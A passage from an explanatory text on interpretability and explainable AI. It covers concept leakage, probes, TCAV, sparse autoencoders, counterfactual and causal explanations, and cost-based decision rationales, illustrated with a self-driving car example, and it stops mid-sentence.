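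Researchers have used the word "leakage" for several things. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes between them. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept contains information about another that the true labels wouldn't provide. In task leakage, a predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the final label Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ ; Y) > I(C ; Y)

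Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Some models also have a deliberate bypass, which lets information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts. Removing the bypass can make the predictions substantially worse, presumably because the named concepts left out something important.

Leakage can be measured in several ways. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy any model could achieve from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 85 percent and a model scores 91 percent, the extra 6 points must come from information outside those concepts. This test can miss leakage, because a model with poor concept detectors could leak a good deal and still score below 85 percent. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are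 Foundation Models the Answer?* instead uses the concepts least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values contain information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to estimate leakage. The measure detected the expected trends in artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it. The paper leaves real-world datasets to future work.

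Leakage also undermines the main practical benefit of a bottleneck, which is that people can correct its concept scores. If someone corrects the car's torso score from 0.91 to 1, they erase the hidden information about position along with the error, and the prediction may get worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this point about human corrections in general. One defence is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix, and rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about the concepts. The same paper warns that concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of one, may leak more than ordinary bottlenecks.

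### Looking for a concept with a linear probe

Most networks in use have no bottleneck, so any concepts have to come from the values inside them. A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. Researchers run labelled images through a finished network and record the list of activations, h, at one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the concept from that list:

P(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b)

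The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The network doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new images, that layer contains information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract.

The network may not use a concept even if a probe can detect it. A probe might identify the colour of someone's coat from a pedestrian detector's activations simply because colour is in the image and the network hasn't removed it. Suppose the rest of the network computes its output as another weighted sum, r · h, where h is the vector of activations. Moving the activations a small distance ε in the probe's direction, w, changes the output by ε(r · w). If r and w are at right angles, this change is zero, so the probe could be 99 percent accurate even though the concept has no influence on the output.

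A probe can also learn the wrong concept. If nearly all the training pictures with torsos also contain heads, a "torso" probe may be detecting heads instead. If a probe fails to find a concept, the system might still represent it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

### Testing whether a concept direction matters

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) tests whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It begins much like a probe. A user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, points from the random side of the classifier's boundary to the striped side.

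The second step is to ask what would happen to the score for a class, such as "zebra", if the activations moved slightly in that direction. For an image with activations h, this sensitivity is

S = ∇f(h) · v

where f is the class score as a function of the activations and ∇f is its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes in each direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of the images in the class for which S is positive. If S is positive for 85 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.85. A random direction can also produce a high score by luck, so users compare the result with vectors trained on random sets of pictures.

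TCAV comes closer than a probe to showing that the network uses a concept, and it lets users define concepts with their own examples. But the score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image scores higher than one with a large effect on half of them. The score also describes a whole class, so a passenger who asks about one stop would need the value of S for that image. The gradient covers only very small changes, in a direction that may not match anything a camera could photograph. To get firmer evidence, researchers have to change the concept in the image and see how the network's output changes.

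### Naming single units

Network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, starts with the network's units and looks for a name for each. It applies to networks whose units produce a map of where in the image they respond. The researchers compare each map with pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. They keep only the positions where the unit responds most strongly, and measure the overlap with each concept over the whole set of images:

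overlap = area in both the unit's region and the concept's region / area in either

Suppose a unit in the car's network responds strongly to 100 pixels, annotators have marked 150 pixels as torso, and 50 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25. That would count as a good match, since Bau and colleagues called a unit a concept detector if the overlap was above just 0.04.

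According to Gunning and Aha, a team at Raytheon BBN Technologies built a system of this kind for the DARPA program. The team matched individual neurons to concepts so that the system could produce explanations such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". An overlap score does not justify the word "because", since it shows only what a neuron responds to. Only a further test could show that the neuron contributed to the answer "bicycle".

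The names can also be too coarse. In the example, half of the unit's strongest responses lie outside any torso, so the label "torso" does not cover them. Mu and Andreas addressed this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) by allowing logical combinations of concepts. Their search starts with the best single concepts, joins each to another concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the most promising results, and repeats until the combinations reach a maximum length.

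Suppose 40 of the stray pixels lie on coats, and the images contain 60 coat pixels altogether, none of them on a torso. The label "torso OR coat" covers 210 pixels and shares 90 with the unit, so the overlap rises to 90 / (100 + 210 − 90), or about 0.41. A developer now has a good idea why the car might stop for a coat on a hook.

Part of the improvement from longer labels is automatic, because a search that can still return its best short label never does worse when longer ones are allowed. A label with ten terms may fit the test images closely but mean very little to a person. Like network dissection, the method describes only a unit's strongest responses and can use only the concepts that annotators have marked.

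### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle the many-to-many mapping between a network's units and the things they respond to. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations x as a longer list z, in which only a few entries are active for any one image, and then reconstructs x from that list. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form:

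z = σ(Wₑ(x − b)) and x̂ = W_d z + b

The matrix Wₑ encodes, W_d decodes, b is a constant offset, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ resemble x while keeping z sparse. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a latent, will correspond to one concept. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what the latents mean.

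Nothing in an autoencoder's training guarantees that its latents mean anything to people. A concept such as "striped belly" may split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A general latent may miss cases that more specialised latents cover. Two concepts that usually occur together may end up in a single latent. Because the autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, a latent can capture a real pattern in them and still have no effect on the network's output.

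Klotz and colleagues tested how well latents match human concepts in two widely used vision models: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on bird photographs from CUB and everyday scenes from COCO. For each labelled concept, they looked for the latent, or small group of latents, that was active on the images with that label. Groups consistently matched the concepts better than single latents did. When they allowed up to 20 latents per concept in one of the autoencoders, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five.

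They also trained linear probes on the same activations to see how much information the activations contained. The autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs performed well below the probes. Much of what the model encodes about birds is therefore easy to decode but doesn't appear as a separate latent, and an explanation that lists active latents would leave it out.

A match can still be a coincidence, so Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one thing at a time. For example, they used an image generator to replace a bird's plain breast with a spotted one, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. A group of latents that represents spots should switch on when spots are added, and one that represents umbrellas should switch off when the umbrella is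 removed.

Larger autoencoders often matched the labelled concepts better but did worse on the second test, which measured their response to edits. With one type, trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the matches generally improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Among the autoencoders trained on everyday scenes, those whose groups of latents matched the concepts better overall did not respond noticeably better to edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

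Some individual failures are easy to see. A latent that matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. A group that matched "orange upper parts" responded to orange birds in general, including birds with orange undersides. An explanation that used these names would sound precise but misstate what the system had recognised.

The latents were also less selective than one would like. Klotz and colleagues checked groups of latents matched to concepts that the edits weren't supposed to change. On average, these groups switched on or off in 12 percent of cases for everyday scenes and 21 percent for birds. The researchers consider these rates low, but the rate for birds is about one in five. Imperfect edits may explain some of the changes, since the researchers estimate that up to about 10 percent of the bird pairs they didn't check by hand contain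 errors.

Earlier claims about sparse autoencoders may need to be re-examined, because several common scores for evaluating them failed a basic check. Klotz and colleagues applied the scores to trained autoencoders, an untrained one, and random activations. One score, which measures whether a latent responds to similar images, barely differed between the three. Another was better for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Their own test, which uses edited images, gave scores near zero for both the untrained autoencoder and the random activations.

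Scores based on similarity have other weaknesses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of the images that most strongly activate a latent belong to the same class. It reports that a new way of training sparse autoencoders notably improves this measure, in a test using autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on the activations of an image network. But a latent that responded to tennis courts could score well even if its label was "sports ball". *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that the models researchers use to judge image similarity differ in how similar they rate images overall, which could affect the scores. It also tests whether concepts matter to the model's function by deleting them.

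Even the stricter test can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level patterns that have no common name but still matter to the model. If the car's network had a latent for coats on hooks, their method would name it correctly only if annotators had labelled coats.

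## Explaining what would have happened otherwise

To find out whether something made a difference to a decision, someone has to change it and see whether the decision changes too. They can make the change in the system's input, inside the model, or out in the world. For the stopped car, these are three separate questions:

- What if the input had been different? An engineer edits the camera image, perhaps by painting over the torso, and runs the car's software on the edited image.
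- What if a concept inside the model had been different? The engineer leaves the image alone but changes the torso signal before the car computes p.
- What if the world had been different? The engineer asks what the car would have done if the pedestrian had not been there.

The answers can differ because painting over the torso in the image may also disturb the head detector, while changing the torso signal doesn't affect it. Engineers can answer the questions about the image and the torso signal by running the software again. The question about the world requires a causal model, because they can't replay what happened on the street, and even a driving simulator relies on assumptions about what else would have changed.

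### The nearest input that changes the output

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different one. One of their examples is a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The method searches for a changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

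Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the user wanted, and d measures distance. The first term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. In practice, the program raises the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Suppose an engineer wants an image that is similar to the recorded one but would make the car compute p = 0.6 and only slow down. Image A is at distance 1 and gives p = 0.75. Image B is at distance 3 and gives exactly 0.6. A scores 0.0225λ + 1 and B scores 3. The search selects the image with the lower score, which is B when λ is above about 89.

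To measure distance, Wachter and her colleagues divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then added up the results. This puts income and age on a comparable scale and favours answers that change only a few features.

The method suits loan applications better than images, where the features are pixels. Slight changes to thousands of pixels can alter a network's output even though a person sees no difference in the image. Such an image is very near the original by the formula, but the passenger would learn nothing from it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have succeeded if the pedestrian had worn brighter clothes. But the system's input consists of pixels, and people can draw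 false conclusions about clothes from experiments on pixels.

One remedy is to search only among images that an image generator can produce, so that the answer at least resembles a photograph. Another is to change concepts instead of pixels.

### Removing a signal from the car

There are two ways to remove the torso signal from the car's calculation, and they give different values of p. For simplicity, "a pedestrian" here means someone about to step out, since that is what p measures. The head detector fires with probability 0.9 if there is a pedestrian and 0.1 if there isn't. The torso detector's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

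The engineer can make the car ignore the torso detector. The calculation then uses only the head, and p is 0.5. Alternatively, the engineer can make the detector report that there is no torso. This is evidence against a pedestrian, because a silent torso detector is less likely when a pedestrian is there:

torso multiplier = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

odds = 1/9 × 9 × 0.25 = 0.25, so p = 0.2

The car slows down in both cases, so the passenger could accept "without the torso, the car would have slowed down" under either reading. The choice of reading matters when both signals are removed. If the car ignores both detectors, p stays at its starting value of 0.1 and the car slows down, but if both detectors report finding nothing, p falls to about 0.003 and the car keeps its speed.

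| Head detector | Torso detector | p | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 0.80 | Stop |
| Fires | Silent | 0.20 | Slow down |
| Silent | Fires | 0.047 | Slow down |
| Silent | Silent | 0.003 | Keep speed |

An explanation that begins "without the head and torso" therefore has to specify whether the evidence was missing or negative.

### Sets of concepts that are enough, or that make the difference

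Most networks have no separate torso signal to switch off, so researchers have to alter the activations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, do this to find two kinds of explanation:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever happens to the others.
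- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when all the others remain.

"Minimal" means that no smaller set within it would do. Several different sets can be minimal for the same image.

If erasing a signal means ignoring it, the car's stop has two contrastive explanations. Ignoring the torso detector lowers p to 0.5, and ignoring the head detector lowers it to about 0.31. Either change prevents the stop. The only abductive explanation contains both signals, because neither alone is enough to make the car stop.

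This also illustrates the general rule that an abductive explanation must share at least one concept with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, erasing the contrastive set could change the prediction while leaving the abductive set intact. One of the paper's search programs uses this rule to look for both kinds of explanation together.

Canizales and colleagues use "contrastive" more loosely than Miller, whose foil is the particular outcome that someone expected. They count any change in the prediction. The UCLA team's "fault-lines" also use small sets of concepts, but contrast the prediction with a particular alternative.

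Canizales and colleagues take their concepts from CLIP, so they don't need labelled images. They write captions that mention a concept, put them through CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get a direction for that concept. Linear maps translate between CLIP's activations and those of the network they want to explain. One of their three erasure methods makes the smallest change to the activations that sets the erased concept's strength to zero and keeps the strength of the other concepts the same.

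The team tested three networks on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images, using vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. For some images, "harbour" was enough to keep the prediction "ship", and "forest" was enough to keep "deer". A developer would want to know this, because the network might see a ship in an empty harbour or miss a deer in a field.

The number of explanations was a problem. For one group of car photographs, one version of the search found an average of about 550 abductive and 1,600 contrastive explanations per image. Most applied to only a few images, but in each of the four groups the team analysed in most detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Shorter explanations tended to cover more images. A developer could start with the explanations that cover the most images, but these describe how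 the network usually classifies images and may miss whatever was unusual about the image a user is asking about.

Some of the most widely shared explanations were strange. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for farmland was "fairy". The network may rely on something irrelevant in these images, or the concept directions may not match their names. Canizales and colleagues found the most irrelevant concepts in the network VGG19, and suspect that inaccurate translation to and from CLIP may be responsible.

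The abductive explanations also rest on the doubtful assumption that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. The search relies on this assumption because it tests each explanation only once, with all the remaining concepts erased. A full test would require trying every combination of the remaining concepts, which is 2²⁹⁰ combinations if the vocabulary has 300 concepts and the explanation has 10.

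Canizales and colleagues checked this by restoring random concepts. The prediction stayed the same in 99 percent of checks for one group of images, but in only 53 percent for another. Some sets of concepts may therefore be enough to produce the original prediction on their own, but not when other concepts are restored.

The contrastive explanations are better supported, because the search erases the set and checks that the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues prove that the definition of these explanations doesn't require the assumption. But one of their programs shrinks sets by dropping one concept at a time, so without the assumption it could miss a smaller set reachable only by dropping two at once.

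Correlated concepts are also a problem for erasure. If "boat" and "sea" have nearly the same direction, a program can remove one and preserve the other only by making a large change to the activations. The changed activations might be ones that no photograph would produce, and the network's response to them could be as misleading as its response to an unrealistic image.

### CAMEL and the effects of internal features

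A team led by Charles River Analytics took up the problem of impossible activations during the DARPA program. Its system was CAMEL, short for Causal Models to Explain Learning, and its partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, describe an early version for image networks. It works in four steps:

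1. Train autoencoders at three or four depths in the network. Each compresses the activations into a set of feature maps and then reconstructs them. The training heavily penalises any reconstruction that changes the network's final output.
2. Run many images through the network, switching off each feature map at random with probability 0.1, and record what happens to the later features and the output.
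3. Reduce each feature map to one of two values, and fit a causal diagram in which the features at each depth depend only on those at the previous depth.
4. Use the diagram to rank the features by their effect on the output.

The autoencoders are meant to keep the altered activations realistic. Each one learns which activations normally occur together, so the team hoped its reconstructions would preserve those patterns even after a feature was switched off.

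The ranking compares the output when a feature has a fixed value with the output when it can vary:

effect = P(output | do(feature = value), evidence) − P(output | evidence)

The word "do" means setting the value by hand instead of observing it. The evidence excludes anything that the feature influences. If the network would report a pedestrian with probability 0.9 when someone fixes a feature at "high", and 0.8 when nobody fixes it, the effect of "high" is 0.1. The expected causal effect averages this effect over the feature's possible values, weighted by how likely each value is given everything that was observed.

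In a network that detects pedestrians, a feature that responded to a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while one that responded to feet had an expected effect of only about 0.0007. Visible feet therefore seem to matter little to that network. But people chose the names "outline" and "feet" by looking at images with similar feature maps, so these names could be wrong in the same ways as the names that researchers give to single units.

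Harradon and colleagues wanted CAMEL to answer questions such as how likely a car would have been to turn right if there had been no pedestrian in the image. Their experiments changed features inside the network but did not answer such questions, because removing a pedestrian changes whatever the pedestrian caused, which may include several features at once.

### Structural causal models and Pearl's three steps

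A structural causal model represents how the world produces what a system observes. It consists of a set of variables, each with an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the light or dirt on the lens. Given the values of the causes and the noise, the equation produces exactly one result.

The car needs three equations. X is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there isn't:

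- The head detector fires if U_H < 0.1 + 0.8X.
- The torso detector fires if U_T < 0.2 + 0.6X.
- The car's action follows from the two detectors, as in the table above.

The noise terms U_H and U_T can each take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, which reproduces the detectors' firing rates. When a pedestrian is present, for example, the head detector fires if U_H is below 0.9.

The equations also assume that U_H and U_T are independent. They assume too that anything that triggers a detector without a pedestrian would also trigger it with one, since a value below 0.1 is also below 0.9.

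Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, calculates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what actually happened. Pearl calls this abduction.
2. Change the variable by hand, and disconnect it from its usual causes. This is the action step.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the variable, keeping the inferred noise. This is the prediction step.

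Keeping the noise makes the answer about this particular stop, with the same light and the same dirt on the lens.

### If the pedestrian had been absent

Suppose there really was a pedestrian by the van and both detectors fired. An investigator wants to know what the car would have done if the pedestrian had not been there.

First, the investigator infers the noise. The head detector fired with a pedestrian present, so U_H must be below 0.9. The torso detector fired too, so U_T must be below 0.8. All values within those ranges remain equally likely.

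Next, the investigator sets X to 0. The head detector now fires only if U_H is below 0.1, and the torso detector only if U_T is below 0.2.

Finally, the investigator recomputes the detections. The probability that the head detector would still have fired is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. For the torso detector, it is 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. Since the noise terms are independent, the investigator can multiply these probabilities:

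| Head detector | Torso detector | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 1/9 × 1/4 = 0.028 | Stop |
| Fires | Silent | 1/9 × 3/4 = 0.083 | Slow down |
| Silent | Fires | 8/9 × 1/4 = 0.222 | Slow down |
| Silent | Silent | 8/9 × 3/4 = 0.667 | Keep speed |

The car would have kept its speed with probability 0.667, slowed down with probability 0.306 and still stopped with probability 0.028. A passenger could be told that the car would probably have kept its speed, but that there was a one in three chance it would have slowed down or stopped anyway.

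These figures differ from a forecast for an ordinary crossing with no pedestrian. In that forecast, we know nothing about the noise, so both detectors fire with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The car slows down with probability 0.26 and keeps its speed with probability 0.72. At the actual crossing, a stop is slightly more likely because both detectors fired, which rules out the noise values least likely to set them off.

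The answer also depends on knowing that the pedestrian was real. The car itself knew only that p was 0.8. If nobody has checked, there is a 0.2 probability that there was never a pedestrian to remove, and then the car would have stopped exactly as it did. The probability of a stop becomes

0.8 × 0.028 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.22

This is about eight times as high as the investigator's answer.

### When the causal model is wrong

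A mistake about the noise can also change the answer. Suppose an advertisement on the van can set off both detectors and, in the extreme case, they share one noise term, U. Since both detectors fired with a pedestrian present, U is below 0.8. Without the pedestrian, both would still fire if U were below 0.1, so the probability of a stop is 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125, more than four times the probability with independent noise. Engineers can find this mistake by counting how often the detectors fire together.

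Such counts cannot test the assumption that whatever triggers a detector without a pedestrian also triggers it with one. Suppose the opposite were true, and every condition that triggered the head detector on an empty street would prevent it from firing when a pedestrian was there. That would be odd, but it would produce exactly the same firing rates. Since the head detector did fire when the pedestrian was there, it would certainly not have fired without one, and the probability of a stop would be 0.

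An engineer who is unsure can report a range. If the two detectors' noise is independent but the engineer makes no assumption about what triggers each one, the probability of a stop lies between 0 and 0.028, and the probability that the car keeps its speed lies between 0.667 and 1. The passenger would still learn that the car would probably have driven on.

### A causal model for photographs

*A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to image classifiers. It combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and an image generator. The generator produces an altered photograph from the original and a new list of concepts.

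Suppose a classifier labels someone "young", and a user asks what would have happened if the person had been old. The program infers the noise, sets the concept "young" to false, and works out how likely grey hair and glasses would then have been. It generates a photograph for each combination and gives them all to the classifier. It then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that the classifier labels "old". The total is the probability of sufficiency:

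P(the label would be y′ if the concept were z′ | the actual image and label)

The concept "young" and the label "young" are different variables. The concept describes the person in the photograph, while the label is the classifier's output, which can be wrong.

Bjøru and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for features such as glasses and smiling. For one woman, making her old changed the label only if she was also given grey hair or glasses. The probability of sufficiency was 0.121, because an older version of her might have had grey hair or glasses.

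A program that treated the concepts as independent would have changed only her age, and its answer would have been 0. This mistake can get worse as the vocabulary grows. If every visible sign of age had its own concept, changing "young" alone would leave the image unchanged, and the classifier would seem to ignore age completely.

The preprint *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also calculates the result when the program draws new values for grey hair and glasses instead of inferring the noise. The result was 0.137. The difference is small here, but only the calculation that keeps the inferred noise is about this particular woman.

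The method also works for groups. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier labelled young, grey hair would have been enough to change the label in 32 percent of cases. Glasses would have done so in only 0.2 percent. The figure for grey hair was 58 percent for men and 18 percent for women, a difference that a developer might want to investigate before anyone used the classifier.

### Correlated concepts and flawed generators

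The same paper compares the method with TCAV, using a second classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful feature for people labelled unattractive, with scores of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Bjøru and colleagues calculated the probability that adding arched eyebrows would change the label, but they did so only for the young people in this group. The probability was just 0.034 for the women and 0.003 for the men.

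Some of this gap is expected, because TCAV counts any push towards a label, however weak. But for young men who already had arched eyebrows, removing the arch changed the label to "attractive" in 21 percent of cases, so TCAV may have given the wrong direction for the effect. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts could be the reason. TCAV learns a concept from ordinary photographs, in which arched eyebrows may often appear with makeup. The researchers' own method tries to change only the eyebrows.

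That comparison depends on the generator changing only the requested feature. The generator treats age as either young or old, so it may make a person who is nearly old look younger even when the user asked only for different hair. This could change the label, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to the hair. The preprint also acknowledges that the grey-haired images were poorer in quality, which may have helped change one man's label. The researchers checked the generated images mainly by eye.

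Bjøru and colleagues also had to choose a causal graph. A program found which concepts were related in the data, and a language model usually decided which of them was the cause. The resulting graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling, although they note that gender probably has no direct influence on smiling and that the selection of photographs might explain the link. They treated age and gender as independent, even though the two were correlated in the data. Expert knowledge can correct a graph in this way, but an expert's mistake would also affect the explanations.

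Bjøru and colleagues point out that even with the right graph, no amount of data, including data from experiments, is enough to determine the equations exactly. They therefore calculate the range of answers that all the models consistent with the data would give. For the woman in the photograph, the range was 0.121 to 0.138, so the choice of equations hardly mattered. For rare combinations of features, it can be as wide as 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well could then give opposite explanations, one with a probability of 0 and the other with a probability of 1.

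### Choosing among many true answers

A correct causal model can still supply too many counterfactuals. The car has two equally near ones, because it would have slowed down if the torso detector alone had not fired, or if the head detector alone had not. *DiCE*, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, returns several counterfactuals chosen to differ from each other, which gives the user a fuller picture but more to read.

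Druce and colleagues ran into this problem when their work on CAMEL moved from image networks to agents that play video games. They trained a separate causal model to predict an agent's actions from variables that a player would recognise, such as the number of enemies. Almost always, many different changes would have altered the agent's decision. One large change might be enough, or several small ones together. One change could also strengthen or weaken the effect of another.

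The obvious remedy is to rank the answers, but nobody has a reliable rule for doing so. Druce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a well-known puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People mention only the gardener, presumably because watering them was the gardener's job. A program that counts changes can't distinguish between these answers, since each changes one person's behaviour.

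Some agents pose the opposite problem, because there are no consistent counterfactuals to report. The team trained an agent to play *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent often finished the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. The researchers expected to find that it had turned west to avoid an enemy and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there. But when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's reactions followed no pattern and its score fell sharply.

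The fault lay with the agent, which had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and not with the explanation system. More varied training helped in another game, *CoinRun*. After training on 10,000 variants, one learning algorithm coped with 90 percent of new variants and another with 80 percent. Engineers who want useful counterfactual explanations may therefore have to improve the agent's training first.

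Druce and colleagues used a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* for their final user study. Participants defended a base against waves of enemies and could hand over half of their soldiers to an AI. The researchers had planted specific faults in the AI. One fault made it stop attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. CAMEL showed participants which factors had led to each of the AI's actions in a recording of the game.

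After seeing the explanations, participants predicted better when the AI would fail and scored higher. Some also positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies away from the area that triggered a fault. The planted faults were well suited to this kind of explanation because each depended on a few things that players could see and change.

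## Explaining why an action was chosen

A passenger may accept that the car recognised a pedestrian and would have slowed down on weaker evidence, but still want to know why the threshold for stopping is 0.65. Explaining that requires a decision rationale. In the invented car, the threshold comes from the penalties its designers assigned to each action.

### The costs behind the car's rule

Instead of rating how good an outcome is (its utility), engineers often rate its cost, which is the same number with the sign reversed. Since an action can have several outcomes, its expected cost is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. The car picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

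- Keeping its speed costs 200p. There is no delay, but a pedestrian who steps out costs 200.
- Slowing down costs 2 + 20p. The delay costs 2, and a pedestrian who steps out costs only 20, because the car is less likely to hit them and would do less harm.
- Stopping costs 15, all of it for delay.

Both thresholds follow from these costs. Stopping has a lower expected cost than slowing down when 15 < 2 + 20p, which means p > 13/20, or 0.65. Keeping speed has a lower expected cost than slowing down when 200p < 2 + 20p, which means p < 2/180, or about 0.011.

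At p = 0.8, the costs are:

| Action | Delay | Collision risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Slow down | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Stop | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A passenger who expected the car to slow down needs only the last two rows. Compared with slowing down, stopping adds 13 of delay and removes 16 of collision risk. The margin is narrow, since the car would have slowed down instead if the designers had increased the weight on delay by more than about 23 percent. For the car to keep its speed, they would have had to weight delay more than 72 times as heavily. A passenger in a hurry could therefore reasonably argue that the car should have slowed down rather than stopped, but could hardly dispute the decision to brake.

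The rationale depends on the accuracy of p. If the two detectors provide partly overlapping evidence and the correct p is 0.67, stopping reduces risk by only 13.4, and raising the weight on delay by about 3 percent would reverse the choice.

### Choices that lead to further choices

The car's rule treats each decision as if it were the last. But a car that slows down can still stop a second later, so the consequences of slowing down depend on what the car does next. Researchers usually describe problems with a sequence of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

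A policy specifies an action for every state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, usually with later rewards counted for less. Many learned agents estimate Q-values and take the action with the highest one. If a car's Q-values were −15 for stopping and −18 for slowing down, it would stop, but the two numbers would not show why stopping had the higher value.

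### Planners with explicit costs

The rationale is easiest to obtain from a planner whose designers wrote the costs down separately. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, worked with a robot that drives through a building. It tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. The cost of each step is a weighted sum:

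C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ × QAᵢ(s, a)

Here QAᵢ is the expected amount of one thing the designers care about, such as minutes or collisions, and kᵢ is its weight. Because the planner keeps these amounts separate, it can calculate the expected minutes and collisions for any route.

The robot also needs sensible alternatives to compare with its own route. For each quantity, the program searches for the best route that improves it by at least a certain amount. The resulting routes are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route is better in one respect without being worse in another. The robot then states what an alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement isn't worth it. For example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If no route improves a quantity, the robot reports that the quantity is already at its best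 possible value.

Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so an expected total would mean little. The robot instead reports that it expects to be, for example, "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2".

"Not worth it" doesn't specify how many minutes of delay the robot treats as equivalent to one collision, but a user can work out a lower bound. If the two routes differ only in time and collisions, a robot that refuses to save 5 minutes when doing so would add 0.4 collisions must treat one collision as worse than 12.5 minutes of delay.

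Sukkerd and her co-authors tested the explanations by asking people whether the robot's plan was the best available for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved participants' accuracy and confidence. This is a good test of a rationale because participants had to notice when the robot's priorities differed from the preferences they were given.

### Splitting a learned value into kinds of reward

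An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually receives a single number as its reward, even if its designers calculated that number from several parts. When such an agent swerves in a racing game, its Q-values don't show whether it was avoiding an obstacle or heading for the goal. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed giving the agent the parts separately. It learns one Q-value for each kind of reward, c, and chooses its action by their sum:

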